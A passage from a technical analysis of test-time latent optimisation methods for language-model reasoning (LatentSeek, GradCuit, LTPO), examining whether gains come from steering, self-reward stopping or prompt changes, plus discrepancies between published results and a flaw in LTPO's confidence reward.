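The rival account is compatible with a result from Li and colleagues that seems to count against it. They added random noise once to the hidden states on GSM8K and let the model continue. Accuracy averaged about 72% in the boxed format and 61% in JSON, slightly below plain CoT in both, so disturbance alone doesn't help. But they added the noise for every answer, right or wrong, with no grading and no second attempt. If a disturbance simply gives the model another try, a single ungraded try should score about the same as the first one, as it did here. In Yu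 and colleagues' experiments with GradCuit, repeated random steps in a middle layer did about as well as LatentSeek's reward-guided steps.

Best-of-N provides a better objection, since it also gives the model fresh attempts and uses the same self-reward to choose among them. In the JSON format on GSM8K, LatentSeek averaged 77.2%, against 66.7% for best-of-N with ten samples. If fresh attempts explained all of LatentSeek's gain, the two scores should be closer. But about 70% of the total gap across models comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 44% with LatentSeek, 15% with plain greedy CoT and only 8% with best-of-ten. Random sampling apparently damaged that model's answers, and LatentSeek avoids this by decoding greedily. Without that model, the average gap is about 4 points, which could come from useful information in the optimised openings or just from greedy continuations being better than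 sampled ones.

### Tests that would separate the two accounts

Direct tests would change only the opening and keep LatentSeek's grading, stopping rule and number of attempts the same. Li and colleagues report none of the three tests below.

| Change to the opening | If the broken words carry reasoning | If the fresh continuation does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with random words of the same length | Accuracy falls | Accuracy barely changes |
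| Rewrite it in normal English with the same apparent meaning | Accuracy may fall, because the rewriting can lose what only the model could use | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Cut it and let the model start again | Accuracy falls | Accuracy barely changes |

Random words are a harsher disturbance than LatentSeek's broken openings, which keep many words from the question. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the benefit of giving a model partial reasoning mainly to relevant content, and little of it to length or a general reasoning style. Broken openings that mention trains, miles and 80 could therefore help a little by keeping the model on the subject, even if they contain no hidden reasoning. A fairer control would shuffle the words of the actual opening.

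Repairing the text can itself lower accuracy. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the models' correct reasoning, accuracy fell and expressions of doubt became rarer. So if accuracy fell after incoherent text was repaired, that would not prove the text had held hidden information, because the repair might have removed phrases that prompt the model to check itself.

Cutting is the cleanest idea, but it needs random sampling because greedy decoding from the bare question would reproduce the rejected CoT answer. Leaving part of the opening in place is also a problem, since *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that truncated reasoning can hurt performance. With only 30% of the usual reasoning budget, Grok kept 80–90% while OpenAI's model fell to 10–27%.

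*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that the position of the final answer also affects experiments that corrupt parts of a chain of thought to find out which parts the model needs. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is X", which a model can copy. When the researchers removed only that line from GSM8K chains and kept the reasoning, the apparent importance of the last part shrank nearly twentyfold for a 3-billion-parameter model. They recommend checking how well the model does from the question alone, describing the format of the chains, and corrupting every position in turn. A similar test of LatentSeek should therefore show the model only the broken opening, without the finished answer.

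The fresh-continuation account seems more likely on the present evidence. It explains the readable arithmetic and the weaker results from later changes without assuming a private form of reasoning. However, the gap to best-of-N remains unexplained, so the openings may still contribute something.

### Unreadable reasoning in other models

The same dispute has arisen over models that were not being optimised at test time. Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found gibberish in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and argued that models still made some use of it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist suspected a technical fault and reran Jose's code through a different company's servers.

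The experiment collected three answers to each of 100 graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 in the original run to 2.3 in the rerun. In the original run, 20% of the answers scored 7 or more, while none in the rerun scored above 5. Accuracy rose slightly overall and much more where the text had been worst. On questions with an average illegibility of at least 7 in the original run, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. So most of R1's gibberish probably came from a badly configured server rather than an alien way of thinking.

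Jose accepted that the faulty setup had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. But Jose pointed out that illegible text could still help a model compared with writing nothing, even if readable text would help more. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this. In a separate experiment with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, Jose had found little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

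Illegibility is also hard to measure. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a later post, describes difficulty in reproducing the effect in open models and the limits of using a language model to judge legibility. Strange text is better documented in OpenAI's o3, which produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* suggests that o3's wording drifted because nothing in training rewarded a human style. The commenter doubts that it is a more efficient language, since an efficient language would be unlikely to repeat the same word.

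These cases have different causes, so they cannot settle what happens in LatentSeek, but they show that odd text alone is poor evidence of a special kind of reasoning. There is even less reason to infer such reasoning in LatentSeek, because its update rule produces broken wording whether or not that wording carries any information.

Even readable text may not show how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected performance, and on a position paper in which Kambhampati's research group urges people to stop treating such text as thinking. If this is right, the readable arithmetic in LatentSeek's answers does not prove how the model reached them. A reader can still check whether 60 + 180 + 126 is 366, which is not possible with incoherent text such as "down step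 two andLet".

### Adding the model's likelihood to the objective

One way to keep the text fluent is to make fluency part of the target. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, adjust the output scores of a draft answer to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = -\lambda\, r(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt together with the text accepted so far, $y$ is the rest of the answer, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The last term is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The reward comes from a separate reward model, so this is not a self-rewarding method, but a self-rewarding method could add the same log-likelihood term.

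In the invented example from earlier, "To solve" has a probability of 57% × 60%, so its log-likelihood is about −1.1. "Let's" has almost the same log-likelihood. If the model gives "find" a probability of 0.1% after "Let", then "Let find" has a log-likelihood of about −8.0. With $\lambda$ at 1 and rewards that differ by at most 1, no reward could make up for that drop. The optimisation can still move from one fluent opening to another, but mixing the two is heavily penalised.

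The term works because it links the positions. Changing "To" to "Let" alters the likelihood of every later word, and the gradient passes that information back to the first position. The reward gradient also passes back through the whole text, because the reward model is differentiable. LatentSeek's update has neither connection. To get a gradient through discrete words, Wang and colleagues use a common approximation. They feed the networks the top-scoring token at each position, but compute the gradient as if they had fed in the softmax probabilities, which vary smoothly.

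The program then uses only the first token of the optimised draft:

1. It samples that token from the adjusted scores.
2. If the token is the same as before, the program keeps it and moves on.
3. If it differs, the unmodified model writes a new continuation from it.
4. The program accepts the new token only if that continuation earns a higher reward. Otherwise it goes back to the original token.
5. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

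The model here also rereads the text so far before each new choice, a second safeguard that is perhaps as important as the first. LatentSeek changes a whole run of words at once, so an odd word can be followed by words computed for a different sentence. Rereading lets the model take the odd word into account. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy improvement of more than 20% on a difficult mathematics benchmark, with roughly 10–40% fewer model calls than strong baselines. Evidently, large gains are possible while keeping text close to what the model would normally write, at least with an outside reward.

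But likelihood measures what the model tends to write, which can include mistakes. If it has misread "sells" in the baker question, "The 5 sold bring it to 17" may be more likely than the correct sentence. Invented facts in a familiar style may likewise be more likely than correct ones. Likelihood can also favour stock phrases with little content, and it favours short answers because an extra token can never raise the total. Raising $\lambda$ reduces these effects, but a large enough reward can then again outweigh the low likelihood of broken text.

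## How much of the improvement comes from the self-reward?

LatentSeek uses the model's verdict both to scale the update to the hidden states (steering) and to decide when to return an answer (stopping). If the verdict helps mainly through stopping, LatentSeek is less like a guided search and more like drawing new answers until the model approves one. In that case, how often the model approves a wrong answer matters most.

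### What the reward changes in an update

The first step of LatentSeek's optimiser, Adam, barely depends on the size of the reward, and its formula shows why. For each adjustable number, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, and a running average of its square, $\hat v$. It then moves the number by

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first update there is only one gradient $g$ to average, so $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$. The fraction is then about +1 or −1 unless $g$ is extremely small, and every number moves by about $\eta$.

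The gradient is the reward multiplied by the direction that makes the current token more likely. A reward of −1 gives a gradient about six times as large as a reward of −0.17, but this factor cancels in the fraction, and the sign is the same because both rewards are negative. So for a given rejected answer, the first update is practically the same whether the answer failed one check or all four. Its direction comes from the tokens in the text and the fact that the model rejected them.

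Later updates depend only weakly on how the reward has changed. Suppose the reward improves from −1 to −0.33 and the gradient is otherwise unchanged. With Adam's usual settings, the second step is 87% as long as it would have been if the reward had stayed at −1.

LatentSeek averages fewer than two updates per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, so stopping may matter most. This is an inference from Adam's formula, not a measured result, and it is weaker for models that search longer, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B in JSON.

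### Removing the verdict, or making it perfect

To test whether the self-reward matters, Li and colleagues replaced every verdict with a constant −1 on GSM8K in the JSON format. Accuracy averaged 63.0%, against 77.2% with the model's own verdicts and 61.6% for plain CoT. They conclude that the self-reward's guidance is essential. The verdicts clearly matter, but this control removes both their guidance and their role in stopping the updates. A reward of −1 never passes the threshold, so under the published stopping rule the program makes all ten updates on every question and returns the last answer, even if the first was right.

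The constant reward also affected the models differently, which the average doesn't show. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 15% to 29%, half its gain from LatentSeek, so disturbing that model's answers evidently helped even when nothing judged the results. The other four models averaged 71.3% with the constant reward, slightly worse than their 73.1% with CoT.

The experiment with one-off random noise has a similar weakness. The noise did not beat CoT, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the gains come from the gradient. But those runs had no grading either, so there was no way to keep good answers and reject bad ones.

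Replacing self-reward with the perfect checker raised accuracy, averaged over both formats, from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Accuracy rose even though the checker's scores don't indicate which direction to search, since every wrong answer gets the same −1, however close it is. Li and colleagues describe the search as close to blind exploration.

This allows a comparison that the paper does not make. While the loop is running, the perfect checker and the constant reward both give a reward of −1, so they should produce the same updates and differ only in when they stop. Four of the five models used the same learning rate and share of tokens with the perfect checker as with self-reward, and presumably with the constant reward too. With the checker, these four averaged 93.6% on GSM8K over both formats. Even if they solved every boxed question, they must have averaged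 at least 87% on JSON, compared with 71% for the constant reward. Stopping at the right moment therefore added about 16 points or more on JSON, without better-directed updates.

When a checker compares each attempt with the correct answer, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, so the results measure how often the model ever finds the answer. In the most extensive test of this kind, Li and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-1.5B up to 256 updates per question. The model reached 82.8% on MATH-500 after an average of 62 updates, and 23.3% on AIME 2024 after an average of 212. They compare this with 81.8% and 20.0% for a search method that drew 256 samples per question, but that method relied on a trained reward model and had no access to the answers. A fairer comparison would also apply the perfect checker to 256 samples drawn without updates.

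An external reward model does not always work better than the model's self-reward. When Li and colleagues used a trained mathematics reward model, accuracy on GSM8K in JSON was only 64.8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 28%, about the same as with the constant reward. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8 points over CoT, while Qwen2-7B lost 4. They attribute the poor results to noisy scores. Another possible explanation is that the reward model was trained on ordinary solutions and scores LatentSeek's broken openings unreliably.

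### Why 83% agreement says little

Li and colleagues also compared the self-reward with the answer key on GSM8K in JSON, counting rewards above −0.2 as approval. The two agreed on an average of 82.7% of all the answers the search produced, ranging from 77% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 90% for Qwen2.5-14B. High agreement doesn't necessarily mean the self-reward is a good judge, because the rate combines how often it approves right answers with how often it rejects wrong ones, and depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

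Two judges can be equally accurate and still improve a model's results by different amounts. In one invented case, a model gets 60 of 100 attempts right, and its judge approves 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. In another, a model gets 80 of 100 right, and its judge approves all 80 and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Each judge's verdicts match the answer key on 82 attempts. If the program returns only approved answers, the accuracy of what it returns rises from 60% to 82% for the first model but only from 80% to 82% for the second, because the second judge approves almost everything.

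Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts had the highest agreement with the answer key, at 90%. However, 92% of its first answers in this format were right, so a judge that approved every first answer would have agreed with the key 92% of the time. The published 90% also covers later attempts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it is still weak evidence that this model can spot its own mistakes.

The false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the model approves, is more informative. Mistral-7B hardly ever rejected an answer, and the update counts imply that it approved about nine in ten of its wrong first answers in the boxed format on GSM8K.

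### A simple model of stopping

How much could stopping achieve alone? Suppose every attempt is right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The judge approves right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the program keeps trying until the judge approves, its accuracy is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 60%, $a$ at 90% and $f$ at 30%, the accuracy of the approved answers is 54/(54 + 12), or 82%. If the judge approves 60% of wrong answers instead, accuracy is 54/(54 + 24), or 69%. If it approves wrong answers as often as right ones, accuracy stays at 60%.

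The table shows what happens when the program may make only a limited number of updates and must then return its latest answer.

| Updates allowed | 30% of wrong answers approved | 60% of wrong answers approved | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 74% | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 79% | 69% | 94% |
| 3 | 81% | 69% | 97% |
| No limit | 82% | 69% | 100% |

Accuracy rises quickly, then flattens at a level that depends on the judge. In this model, later attempts are no better than earlier ones, so the whole rise comes from stopping. The model also predicts that a constant reward and ungraded noise would each leave accuracy about where it started, and both did.

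Li and colleagues report similar curves for GSM8K. With self-reward, accuracy climbs fast and then levels off, which they attribute to the judge's errors, while accuracy with the perfect checker keeps improving. They report that with more updates, self-reward accuracy eventually climbs past the plateau. The simple model doesn't predict this second rise, because in it each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The rise would require either later attempts that are better than early ones, which could be a sign of steering, or a judge whose errors vary a lot from question to question.

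Real attempts are also not independent. A language model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again and approve the wrong answer each time. The independent-attempts model is useful mainly as a warning about what the controls can show. It reproduces the rise from CoT's 62% to LatentSeek's 77% without any steering if the false-acceptance rate is about 43%, which is plausible. That rate was chosen to fit this one result, so the match does not prove that steering is useless. But because the same gain could arise without steering, its size is not evidence that steering helps.

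### GradCuit: changing states in the middle of the network

GradCuit (Yu et al., August 2026) includes a control that comes closer to separating the two jobs. It also avoids the cause of LatentSeek's broken text.

The program adds a fixed sentence after the question: "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." It runs the prompt halfway up the stack of layers, takes the hidden states for that sentence, and treats them as adjustable. The model then writes its whole answer normally, with every new token able to draw on these states through the remaining layers. If the judge rejects the answer, the program changes the states and the model writes a new answer, up to ten times. The update is

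$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(q,y)\,\nabla_{z} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, q)$$

Here $z$ stands for the inserted states and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Unlike in LatentSeek, every token in the answer contributes to the update for every state. Because no token comes directly from an adjusted state, the model chooses each token based on the tokens before it.

The judge is the same model, but it sees only the question and the extracted final answer. It is prompted to check the answer by methods such as substituting it back into the problem, and the reward is 0 if it approves and −1 otherwise. The judge therefore can't be misled by a garbled explanation or penalize a baseless one. For example, it would receive the same input for "The baker has 9 rolls and sells 2, which leaves 7" as for correct working that also ends in 7.

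Yu and colleagues tested five models in two answer formats on three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GradCuit averaged 64.5% over the 30 combinations of model, benchmark and format, compared with 57.9% for CoT. A majority vote over five samples, which uses no judge, came second with 62.1%, ahead of LatentSeek's 60.8%. GradCuit took an average of 2.4 rounds per answer, counting the first attempt.

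To see where the gain came from, they removed parts of the method one at a time. These averages cover the 15 settings in the boxed format.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain CoT | 60.5% |
| Added sentence, states left unchanged | 62.0% |
| Added sentence, states moved in random directions | 64.2% |
| Full GradCuit | 66.6% |

The random version keeps the judge and the stopping rule, so it measures the effect of repeated random changes combined with stopping. Together with the added sentence, it accounts for about 60% of the total gain, and the gradient adds the remaining 2.4 points. GradCuit did better with the gradient than with random directions in 14 of the 15 settings and tied in the other. On the three models for which Yu and colleagues compare the methods directly, the random version averaged 60.6% and LatentSeek, which uses a gradient, averaged 60.3%.

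The paper describes the 2.4 points as the contribution of reward guidance, but the reward is −1 at every update, because the loop ends as soon as the reward is 0. The gradient therefore only pushes the model away from the answer it has just rejected. This can be useful because it makes the model less likely to repeat that answer, but the reward doesn't indicate what to try instead.

The random steps also differ from Adam's in length, not only in direction. Each random step has a length of 0.001. Adam's first step moves every number by about 0.001, and for Llama-3.1-8B the sentence's states contain roughly 50,000 numbers, so the whole step is more than 200 times as long. Random steps of that length might have done better or worse. The states were also stored as 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, so rounding may have erased many of the random changes. If so, very small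 changes, with a judge to decide when to stop, were enough for a gain of about 2 points.

Each result comes from a single run. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 2-point difference is about four questions. Consistency across settings is better evidence for the gradient than any single difference.

Yu and colleagues give one example to show that GradCuit's text stays readable. The task is to find the odd number $t$ below 23 for which $t(t + 2)$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The answer is 17, because 17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1. LatentSeek's revised answer begins "We solve unique integer t, that that" and ends with 20, while GradCuit's begins with an ordinary sentence and ends with the correct answer, 17.

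We would expect this contrast from the two designs, but one example is not enough to measure coherence. The paper's two other examples are also successes for GradCuit. Measuring coherence would require scoring the readability of a sample of outputs chosen without regard to their answers.

### Choosing the best answer without steering

Best-of-N uses the self-reward to choose among samples but not to steer them, so it gives another estimate of what selection can do. In the boxed format on GSM8K, Li and colleagues found that picking the best of three samples with the same self-reward raised average accuracy from 73.4% to 80.5%. LatentSeek reached 83.3%, so selection alone achieved about 70% of its gain. In the JSON format, where random sampling made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers much worse, best-of-three was hardly better than CoT.

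Two experiments on models that read both images and text make the comparison more directly. In one, *LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-96 selection and hidden-state updates on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. Both methods used the same judge and 96 scored candidates per question. The unmodified model scored 65.9%, best-of-96 selection scored 69.5%, and hidden-state updates scored 71.5%. Selection therefore gained 3.6 points, and hidden-state updates gained about 2 more.

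Steering is more likely to work in this method than in LatentSeek. The program samples four continuations per update and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three, so it can push towards a good continuation as well as away from a bad one. It also penalises states for moving far from their original values. However, the full method, which adds written hints from a small helper model, took 52 seconds per question, while best-of-96 took 31 seconds with the same number of candidates. In 52 seconds, best-of-N could have scored about 160 candidates.

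*Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control called "Reward-only", which samples 16 answers and picks one using the paper's reward, without changing the hidden states. The reward is based on how much the image raises the probability the model assigns to an answer. The paper also tests two versions of LatentSeek, one with a reward for reasoning and one with a reward for perception.

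Across two models and two groups of benchmarks, the LatentSeek versions fell below CoT in six of eight averages and beat Reward-only in just one. Ma and colleagues' method, which sends different rewards to different tokens, beat Reward-only in all four of its averages, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The LatentSeek versions had different rewards and fewer attempts than Reward-only, so their poor results can't be attributed to steering alone.

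Where steering beat selection or stopping alone, it typically added no more than 2 or 3 points, although these comparisons use different models, rewards and tasks. LatentSeek's larger lead over best-of-ten in JSON is an exception, and most of that lead comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Why the results change from paper to paper

On GSM8K, Li and colleagues reported average gains over CoT for LatentSeek of 9.9 points in the boxed format and 15.6 in JSON. When Yu and colleagues reran it, the gains were 0.9 and 0.7. On the three models that both teams tested, the gains were 10.0 and 11.4 points in the original experiments and 0.7 and 0.4 in the rerun, so the difference in the teams' sets of models doesn't explain the gap.

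Llama-3.1-8B shows the disagreement most clearly. Ye and colleagues also tested LatentSeek on this model, using its official code.

| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | CoT | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed, Li and colleagues | 50.2% | 78.5% |
| Boxed, Ye and colleagues | 76.9% | 53.2% |
| Boxed, Yu and colleagues | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| JSON, Li and colleagues | 69.1% | 83.7% |
| JSON, Ye and colleagues | not reported | 83.7% |
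| JSON, Yu and colleagues | 76.6% | 78.2% |

Reported scores for plain CoT with the same model and benchmark range from 50% to 82%, a wider spread than any gain from optimisation. So LatentSeek adds 28 points, adds 1 point or loses 24 points, depending on the boxed-answer experiment.

In the boxed format, the 50% and the 82% come from prompts with the same wording, so the wording can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the two programs extract the final answer differently. If Li and colleagues' program missed answers that the model had not put in a box, it would have marked many correct solutions wrong. LatentSeek could then have raised the score just by getting the model to box its answers.

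Several details fit this explanation. In this format, Li and colleagues rewarded three models for following the requested layout, and these gained 28, 16 and 3 points. The two models without that reward gained 1.3 and 0.5 points, though both came from the Qwen2.5 series, which had already learned the boxed style. Best-of-three with the same reward raised Llama-3.1-8B from 50% to 73%, while a majority vote over three samples, which has no layout reward, reached 55%. When Ye and colleagues ran the official code, they got 53% in one table and 50% in another. That is about what the original CoT baseline scored, as one would expect if their run lacked the layout reward. These details don't prove the explanation, and the layout reward can't explain the JSON gains on GSM8K, because those runs did not include it.

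The JSON prompts differ. Li and colleagues asked the model to put its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in another. Yu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and required JSON only for the answer. With plain CoT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66% with the stricter prompt and 80% with the looser one. Because the stricter prompt lowered the baseline, LatentSeek had more room to improve it, and raised the score from 66% to 85%. With the looser prompt, LatentSeek scored 79%, slightly below the baseline.

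The later tests can have the same problem. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA-Diamond, but Yu and colleagues report CoT baselines of 18% for Llama-3.2-3B and 21% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores below chance suggest that some answers were cut off or could not be extracted. GradCuit automatically gives such answers a reward of −1 and tries again, so part of its 11- to 13-point gain for these two models in the boxed format may come from producing a usable answer.

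The rerun also didn't test LatentSeek exactly as published. Yu and colleagues replaced its four weighted checks with their own judge of the final answer, so that all the methods would have the same reward. This makes the comparison with GradCuit fairer, but it may have removed something LatentSeek needed. They also kept LatentSeek's recommended learning rate of 0.03 in the main comparison, where LatentSeek scored 47.6% and GradCuit 53.6% with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. When they later tried seven learning rates on the same model and benchmark, LatentSeek's scores ranged from 47.6%, the same as in the main comparison, to 51.8%, and GradCuit's from 51.4% to 53.8%. GradCuit still leads when each method's best reported score is used, but by 2 points instead of 6.

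## What goes wrong when the reward is the model's confidence?

LatentSeek has to write and grade a full answer for every update. A confidence reward avoids this. LTPO, for example, finishes optimising before the model starts writing its answer. Ye and colleagues released LTPO in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### How LTPO searches

The prompt states the problem, asks for numbered steps and ends with between 2 and 10 placeholder tokens. It tells the model that these tokens "contain compressed latent reasoning information", which it may use or ignore. At first they contain nothing of the kind. The program then tries to find useful vectors for them:

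1. It looks up the input vectors of the placeholders, together called $H$.
2. It adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in $H$. The result, $H + \epsilon$, is a probe.
3. It runs the prompt and the probe through the frozen model once and reads the next-token probabilities at each placeholder.
4. It converts those probabilities into a reward $R$.
5. It moves $H$ slightly towards the probe.
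6. It reduces the noise and repeats from step 2, usually for 20 rounds.
7. The model reads the prompt with the best-scoring vectors and writes its answer by greedy decoding.

The update in step 5 is

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, R(H+\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

The policy gradient is the same as before, except that the sampled output is a set of vectors instead of text. For Gaussian noise, $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ is the direction that makes the probe more likely.

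On AIME 2024 with Llama-3.1-8B, Ye and colleagues found that all 20 rounds of the search took only 1.9 seconds per problem. LTPO's answers were also half as long as CoT's (1,420 tokens against 2,886), which halved the total time. Ye and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the optimised vectors. But LTPO's prompt also includes instructions to work "efficiently" and keep calculations brief, which the CoT prompt lacks, and they report no answer lengths for the same prompt with untuned placeholders.

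LTPO also avoids LatentSeek's broken English, for the same reason as GradCuit, and the printed examples are all readable.

### A formula that can reward uncertainty

At each placeholder, the program takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log P(v)$$

The reward is the average of $C$ over all placeholders, and $k$ is usually 10. Ye and colleagues write that a higher score means a more certain model.

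Because of the minus sign, the score rises when the top ten tokens become less likely. It can still measure confidence because a token with nearly all the probability leaves very little for the other nine, which supply nine of the ten terms. The score therefore mostly measures how unlikely those nine are. The table compares it with ordinary entropy, which is lower when the model is more certain.

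| Next-token probabilities | LTPO score, $k = 10$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 90%, nine at 1%, the rest spread thinly | 4.2 | about 0.6 |
| One token at 90%, the rest spread evenly over 1,000 tokens | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Ten tokens at 10% each | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 128,000 tokens, all equally likely | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The last row gets the highest score, even though every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. (Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.) A distribution with one dominant token would beat that score only if each of the next nine tokens had a probability of about 2 in a million or less. The second row is a milder case of the same problem. Its score is twice that of the first row, although its top token is no more likely and its entropy is higher.

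The problem comes from cutting the list off at ten tokens without checking how much of the total probability they hold. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, a flat distribution would get the lowest possible score. Rescaling the ten probabilities to add up to one would also fix the problem.

This is a property of the published formula, and the results don't show that LTPO has ever found such a state. A trained model may rarely produce a nearly flat distribution, although noisy vectors are unlike the inputs it saw in training. Recording the entropy alongside the reward would show whether LTPO reaches such states.

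### How far the vectors move

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the published settings are $\sigma = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$. With a reward of about 5, the update multiplies $\epsilon$ by 0.01 × 5 / 100, or 0.0005, so $H$ moves 0.05% of the way to the probe.

The moves grow relative to the noise, which shrinks by 10% per round, but they remain small. If the reward stays near 5, each number in $H$ drifts by about 0.08 over all 20 rounds, while the noise in the probes falls from about 10 per number in the first round to 1.4 in the last. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the first update covers about one millionth of the distance to the probe. The largest moves, in some AIME 2024 settings, cover about 1%.

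The direction of each move is not very informative either. With $k = 10$, the score is always at least 2.3, so $H$ moves towards every probe, good or bad. A probe that scores 6.4 pulls $H$ only a third more strongly than one that scores 4.8. This difference would add up to a useful direction over a very large number of probes, but LTPO tries only 20, and ten placeholders in Llama-3.1-8B contain about 41,000 numbers.

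The samot-gc blog's summary of Ye and colleagues' paper makes a similar objection, calling the method "really just random search". It suggests drawing several probes per round and comparing each one's reward with the group's average, so that the update would move away from below-average probes.

LTPO's behavior therefore depends largely on which vectors it keeps. Ye and colleagues say they use the vectors that achieved the highest reward at any point. Since the program measures the reward on the probes, this most naturally means that it keeps the best probe, so LTPO mostly picks the best of 20 random perturbations. If it kept $H$ from the same round instead, the model would answer with almost the original placeholders, and the program would never have measured the reward of those vectors.

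Ye and colleagues do not report an easy control, which would hold $H$ fixed, draw 20 probes and keep the one with the highest reward. In the closest available comparison, Yu and colleagues found that random directions did about as well in their method as LatentSeek's gradient.

Gradients are more likely to have an effect in a related method for models that read images. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests noise between 0.05 and 0.2, while LTPO's initial noise ranges from 1 to 20. With noise in the middle of the paper's range and a reward of 0.5, the vectors would move about 5% of the way to each probe, 100 times as far as in the GSM8K example. The paper's algorithm measures the probe's reward but stores the updated centre.

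Zhang and colleagues first tuned the vectors to match relevant parts of the image, then rewarded predictions that became more concentrated from one vector to the next. This second stage added about 1 point on two visual benchmarks, MMVP and Hull-Bench. On Hull-Bench, accuracy peaked at 15 steps and then fell, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimisation.

### How much LTPO gains

Ye and colleagues tested two Llama models and two Qwen models. One baseline uses the same prompt and placeholders as LTPO but leaves the vectors untuned, which separates the effect of the search from that of the prompt. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over the four models. ASDiv-Aug is a set of elementary-school word problems.

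| Benchmark | CoT | Untuned placeholders | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.7 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| MATH-500 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| ASDiv-Aug | 87.5 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

LTPO has the best average on every benchmark, but some of the gain over CoT comes from the prompt. On ASDiv-Aug, for example, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 79.6% with CoT to 89.5% with untuned placeholders, and the search added another 0.2 points.

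Averaged over the five benchmarks, LTPO beats untuned placeholders by 3 points. About three-quarters of that gain comes from AIME, where LTPO got 28 answers right in 240 attempts and untuned placeholders got 14. Doubling the score is encouraging, but the counts are very small.

The settings also differed from task to task. Ye and colleagues chose them on held-out training questions where they could. AIME has no training set, so they started from settings that worked on GSM8K and made "minimal adjustments". They then tested one fixed configuration on Llama-3.1-8B, and it still beat CoT, averaging 46.8% against 42.4%. Untuned placeholders averaged 45.9% and beat the fixed configuration on all three larger benchmarks. The fixed configuration had a higher average only because it solved two more AIME problems.

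Another test varied $k$ from 5 to 100 on ASDiv-Aug. Accuracy changed by less than 1 point for each model, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But the exact formula would also matter little if the reward had little influence on the answer. Both Llama models scored slightly lower at every value of $k$ than they had with untuned placeholders in the main comparison.

The most impressive scores come from Qwen3-14B with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, LTPO raised accuracy from 75% to 80%, or from 45 to 48 correct answers out of 60. A difference of three problems in a single run could easily be chance, and this test didn't compare LTPO with untuned placeholders.

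The tests outside mathematics also lacked this baseline. On questions about dates, LTPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.4% to 76.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.6% to 62.0%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, it gained less than 1 point with either model. The gains on the date questions are notable, but much of them may come from the prompt.

### A wrong answer with a higher reward

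One MATH-500 question asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that can be written with only the digits 0 and 2. The number must end in 0, and its digits must add up to a multiple of 3, so it needs three 2s. The answer is 2220.

In Ye and colleagues' main example of failure, LTPO chose the wrong answer, 120, because the vectors that led to it had a reward of 6.375, while those that led to 2220 had a reward of 4.781.

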